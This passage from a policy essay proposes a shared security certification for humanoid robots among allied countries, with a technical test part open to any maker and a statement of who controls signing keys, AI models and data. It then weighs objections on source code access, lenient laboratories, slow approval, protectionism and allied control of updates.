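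The EU is considering a law that would give this position some legal force. Freshfields' *Cybersecurity Act 2.0* (2026) describes a January draft that would let the Commission restrict components from "high-risk suppliers". The European Commission's *Cybersecurity package questions and answers* justifies this by citing the risk of foreign interference and critical dependencies. According to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026), high-risk suppliers would lose access to EU funding, public procurement and standard-setting, and companies in critical sectors might have to remove equipment they had bought legally. A European hospital could have to scrap a robot with a valid certificate because of who made its drives. In June ministers still disagreed about the restrictions, which Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers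 from ICT supply chains remains controversial* calls the most sensitive point in the proposal.

Under open technical criteria, any maker can apply for certification and is judged only on test results. Europe's product rules mostly work this way already. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that Mornine, a humanoid from the Chinese company AiMOGA, passed tests against two European cybersecurity standards and can now be sold across the EU. Testing companies benefit from open criteria because they earn a fee whoever makes the robot, and Chinese makers benefit because they gain access to the market. Like any testing, this approach is better at catching careless makers than hostile ones.

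Allied governments could share the technical tests without settling this argument. The certificate would have a technical part, open to any producer, and a separate statement of control. The statement would list who holds each signing key, which country's laws bind that holder, where the AI model runs and where data goes. Japan could accept a robot with an American model, France could refuse the same robot for its nuclear plants, and both could rely on the same test report. The United States could keep its origin rule and use the technical part for the security testing that the rule lacks.

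### Objections

Makers will resist handing over their source code, especially to a laboratory in a country with competing robot companies. The EUCC already requires source code where an evaluation needs it, with safeguards against disclosure, and smart-card makers have worked with similar rules for years. The integrator could also choose a laboratory in a country without a competitor, or let the testers read the code on computers in its own building. The drawback is that everyone else has to trust one laboratory's review of the code. The repeated tests reduce this problem, but the other countries could still miss a hidden function if the lead laboratory missed it and no test triggered it.

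Laboratories also differ in skill, and makers have an incentive to choose the most lenient one. At the EUCC's high assurance level, experts from at least two other countries assess each certification body at least every five years, normally on site. National authorities also re-examine at least 4% of certificates annually, or one in 25. There may not be 25 certified robots for years, so a robot scheme should start with a higher share, perhaps every certificate in its first two years. It should also publish how often the repeated tests disagreed with the originals, which would make an unusually lenient laboratory easy to spot.

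The complaint about slow approval is the best supported. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019, though it still recognizes them. It said that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security and that British developers had shown limited demand. Humanoid software changes faster than most of what the centre was certifying then. One remedy is to fix the length of an evaluation instead of its depth. The *BSZ CSPN mutual recognition agreement*, published by France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, provides for French and German recognition of evaluations in which testers have a set amount of time and report what they found. Robots for research laboratories and locked storerooms could use this shorter evaluation, while robots that work among patients would need a full one. A fixed-time test can miss a difficult flaw,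 so the certificate should state how many days the testers had.

Critics could also call the scheme protectionism disguised as technical standards. They would be right if members wrote tests that only their own companies could pass, or treated a gear's country of origin as a security property. Open applications, published criteria and reasons for every refusal would make such protectionism harder to hide. The statement of control will still put Chinese makers at a disadvantage in many allied countries. This is partly deliberate, and governments should openly defend it as a judgment about who might give orders to a maker rather than present it as a failed test.

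The remaining objection is that an ally can hold the update key. Germany could order the integrator to withhold a repair during a trade dispute, or the American government could stop the AI company from serving foreign hospitals. Neither robot software nor a certificate can prevent such an order, but the certificate can reduce its effects by requiring a second signature for updates, as described earlier, and a tested way for the robot to keep working without the remote model. The hospital robot might store an older, less capable model that can fetch boxes but not open doors. The laboratory would test this by disconnecting the robot from the American servers for a week and checking whether supplies still arrived.
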